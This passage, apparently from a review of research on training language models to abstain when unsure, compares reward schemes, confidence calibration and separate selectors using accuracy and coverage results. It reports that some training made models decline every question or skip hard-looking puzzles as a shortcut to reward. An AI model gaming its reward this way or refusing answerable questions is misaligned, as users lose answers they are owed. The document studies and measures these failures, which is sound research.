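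Assuming the model attempted every problem at c = 0, it got 20.9% right, while the careful version got 17.8% right and declined 73.3%, for a selective accuracy of 67%. The careful version lost about one right answer in seven. Declining the same share of problems at random would have lost about five times as many. But the careful version's average reward was 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.733 = 0.76, and declining everything at this setting earns 0.8, so it still answered slightly too often to maximize its reward.

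In Minesweeper, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for stopping safely (c = 0.5) won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that playing safely kept more games winnable.

They also tested the mathematics model on a sample from *AbstentionBench*. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. An ordinary Qwen3 assistant of the same size scored 0.59. The gain is less impressive given that 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled sample.

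### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that has to answer every question can't collapse into silence. Arora and colleagues compared their method with RLCR, which makes the model state a confidence q with each answer and pays

reward = y − (y − q)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. An honest model states q = p and earns p² on average, which is 0.16 at a 40% chance of being right and 0.64 at 80%. If it always claimed to be certain, it would earn −0.20 and 0.60. Users can choose any threshold afterwards. Che and colleagues recommend this kind of reward as the remedy for collapse, and report that it raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

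Arora and colleagues had less success with RLCR. On AIME, their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked at about step 400 and then fell, while its Brier score kept improving. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up using only the confidence levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Their own method gave more right answers and fewer errors than RLCR with a cut-off, but RLCR's loss of accuracy may explain part of the difference, so the comparison doesn't show which method abstains better.

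Better calibration may also do little to improve abstention. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, calibration training reduced the ECE of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 73% to 2%, but raised its AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64.

That paper's method, ESMA, trains a model's reply to "Do you know the answer?" ESMA makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. Each copy answers a trivia question in one conversation and says whether it knows the answer in another. A copy earns 2 points if it is right and says yes, 1 if it says no, and 0 if it is wrong and says yes. ESMA then shifts the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. When the researchers rewarded only the match between the two replies, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made its wrong answers easy to predict.

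| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 43% | 54% | 46% |
| 1.5B, after | 42% | 38% | 64% |
| 7B, before | 50% | 36% | 67% |
| 7B, after | 61% | 68% | 73% |

After training, the smaller model classified fewer answers as known, but greater caution can't explain the whole gain, because its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, rose from 0.67 to 0.75. The larger model classified almost twice as many answers as known and was still right more often, partly because training had also improved its answers.

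### A separate selector

The last approach does not change the answering model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA. They then trained a selector, a lightly modified copy of the same model, to predict whether an answer was right, given the question and the answer. After calibrating the selector's estimates on 500 more questions, they showed an answer only if its estimate was above a threshold τ.

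They compared the selector with four reinforcement-learning variants and with a cut-off on the model's own P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions. Each method scored 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, so an answer with probability p of being right scores p − τ on average. The table shows coverage and score averaged over thresholds (τ) of 65% and 85%, and selective accuracy calculated from the pooled answers at both thresholds.

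| Method | TriviaQA: coverage (selective accuracy) | Score | NQ-Open: coverage (selective accuracy) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt only | 79% (57%) | −0.141 | 57% (26%) | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 28% (78%) | 0.009 | 10% (52%) | −0.023 |
| Cut-off on P(True) | 20% (77%) | 0.024 | 11% (36%) | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 31% (86%) | 0.042 | 10% (57%) | −0.012 |

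At the 65% threshold, the selector and the P(True) cut-off happened to have almost the same coverage, about 41% and 40%. The selector's answers were right 84% of the time and the cut-off's 77%, so the selector chose better. At the 85% threshold, the cut-off showed two of 2,000 answers (0.1%), while the selector showed 21% and was right on 89% of them. Fitting the original P(True) score to the selector's 8,000 training labels brought no gain, so the selector must have learned something that this score didn't contain.

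The selector still lost many right answers. When the threshold was stated only in the prompt, the model gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions. The selector showed about 26 right and 4 or 5 wrong.

On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the selector beat the cut-off on average but scored below zero, so declining every question would have been better. The score was low partly because the marking program accepted only answers that matched a list, and a partial review found that many answers marked wrong were correct. With those corrected, the selector scored −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt.

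The reinforcement-learning results varied too much between runs to show which variant was best. Terven and colleagues trained these models on only 504 questions, so the comparison with the selector is uneven. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by just 2 percentage points, even for a variant whose reward depended on the threshold in the prompt.

The training method may cause this. Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right twice. At a threshold of 65%, each right answer earns a reward of 0.35 and each wrong one −0.65. At 85%, the rewards are 0.15 and −0.85. Training compares each reply with the others in its group, and the gap between right and wrong is one point at both thresholds. The threshold therefore affects learning only when some of the replies are abstentions.

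### What abstention training adds at equal coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspected that abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers. To check, they split each method's reduction in errors into wrong answers that became right and wrong answers that the model withheld. They compared R-Tuning, *TruthRL* and UCPO, a newer method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The table gives average selective accuracy across three models and three sets of questions, with coverage matched within each row.

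| Abstention method | Trained to abstain | Original model with probe | Model trained for accuracy, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| *TruthRL* | 73% | 69% | 74% |
| UCPO | 68% | 74% | 77% |

Only *TruthRL* did better than the original model paired with a probe, and its advantage came from better answers. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong. A cut-off based on how often the original model's repeated answers agreed did about as well, at 85%.

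These results suggest training a model only to answer correctly and adding a selector afterwards, which gave the best average in every row. But the lead over *TruthRL* is small and comes from Qwen3-8B. *TruthRL* was very slightly ahead on the other two models. Accuracy training also often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the probe after training.

A selector's clearer advantage is that developers can make it more or less cautious just by changing the cut-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained *TruthRL* with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which imply confidence thresholds for answering of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine cases, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. A developer who wanted a more cautious model would therefore have to train it again and might see little change.

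### Learning which questions look hard

Training may also teach a model to skip questions that look hard, a shortcut that Ackerman tried to rule out. About a third of the puzzles in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment were logically complex. With a penalty of 10, the model declined over 95% of these and about 10% of the others. A model that simply skipped complex puzzles would produce much the same pattern.

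A model trained on trivia might learn a shortcut, such as that it does well on actors and badly on historical events. The ESMA researchers tested for such shortcuts by trying their models on three other sets of questions without further training. On all three, the models' claims to know an answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had before training. These sets probably cover many of the same topics as the training questions, so a shortcut could still work on them.

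In a stricter test, the researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. They measured how well its claims to know an answer separated right from wrong answers, using a version of d′ where zero is chance. On the fictional facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which a preference for familiar topics can't easily explain. But the model's threshold for saying yes was in the wrong place. Its claims matched its performance on only 49% of these questions, while always saying yes would have matched on 51%.

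The trained behaviour may also depend on the prompt. Moon's trained version of OLMo 3 lost most of its caution when the prompt also asked for a short reply. Arora and colleagues' model learned to link five levels of caution to five sentences. The *AbstentionBench* test used the same sentences and instructions as the training, so it doesn't show what the model would do if a user asked a question without them.

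The improvement from ESMA carried over to a new prompt that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model's choice to answer or decline matched whether it knew the answer on 78% of questions, up from 60% before training. A version trained with GRPO reached only 65%. But ESMA's model answered fewer questions correctly under this prompt, 41% compared with 51% when the prompt didn't mention declining.
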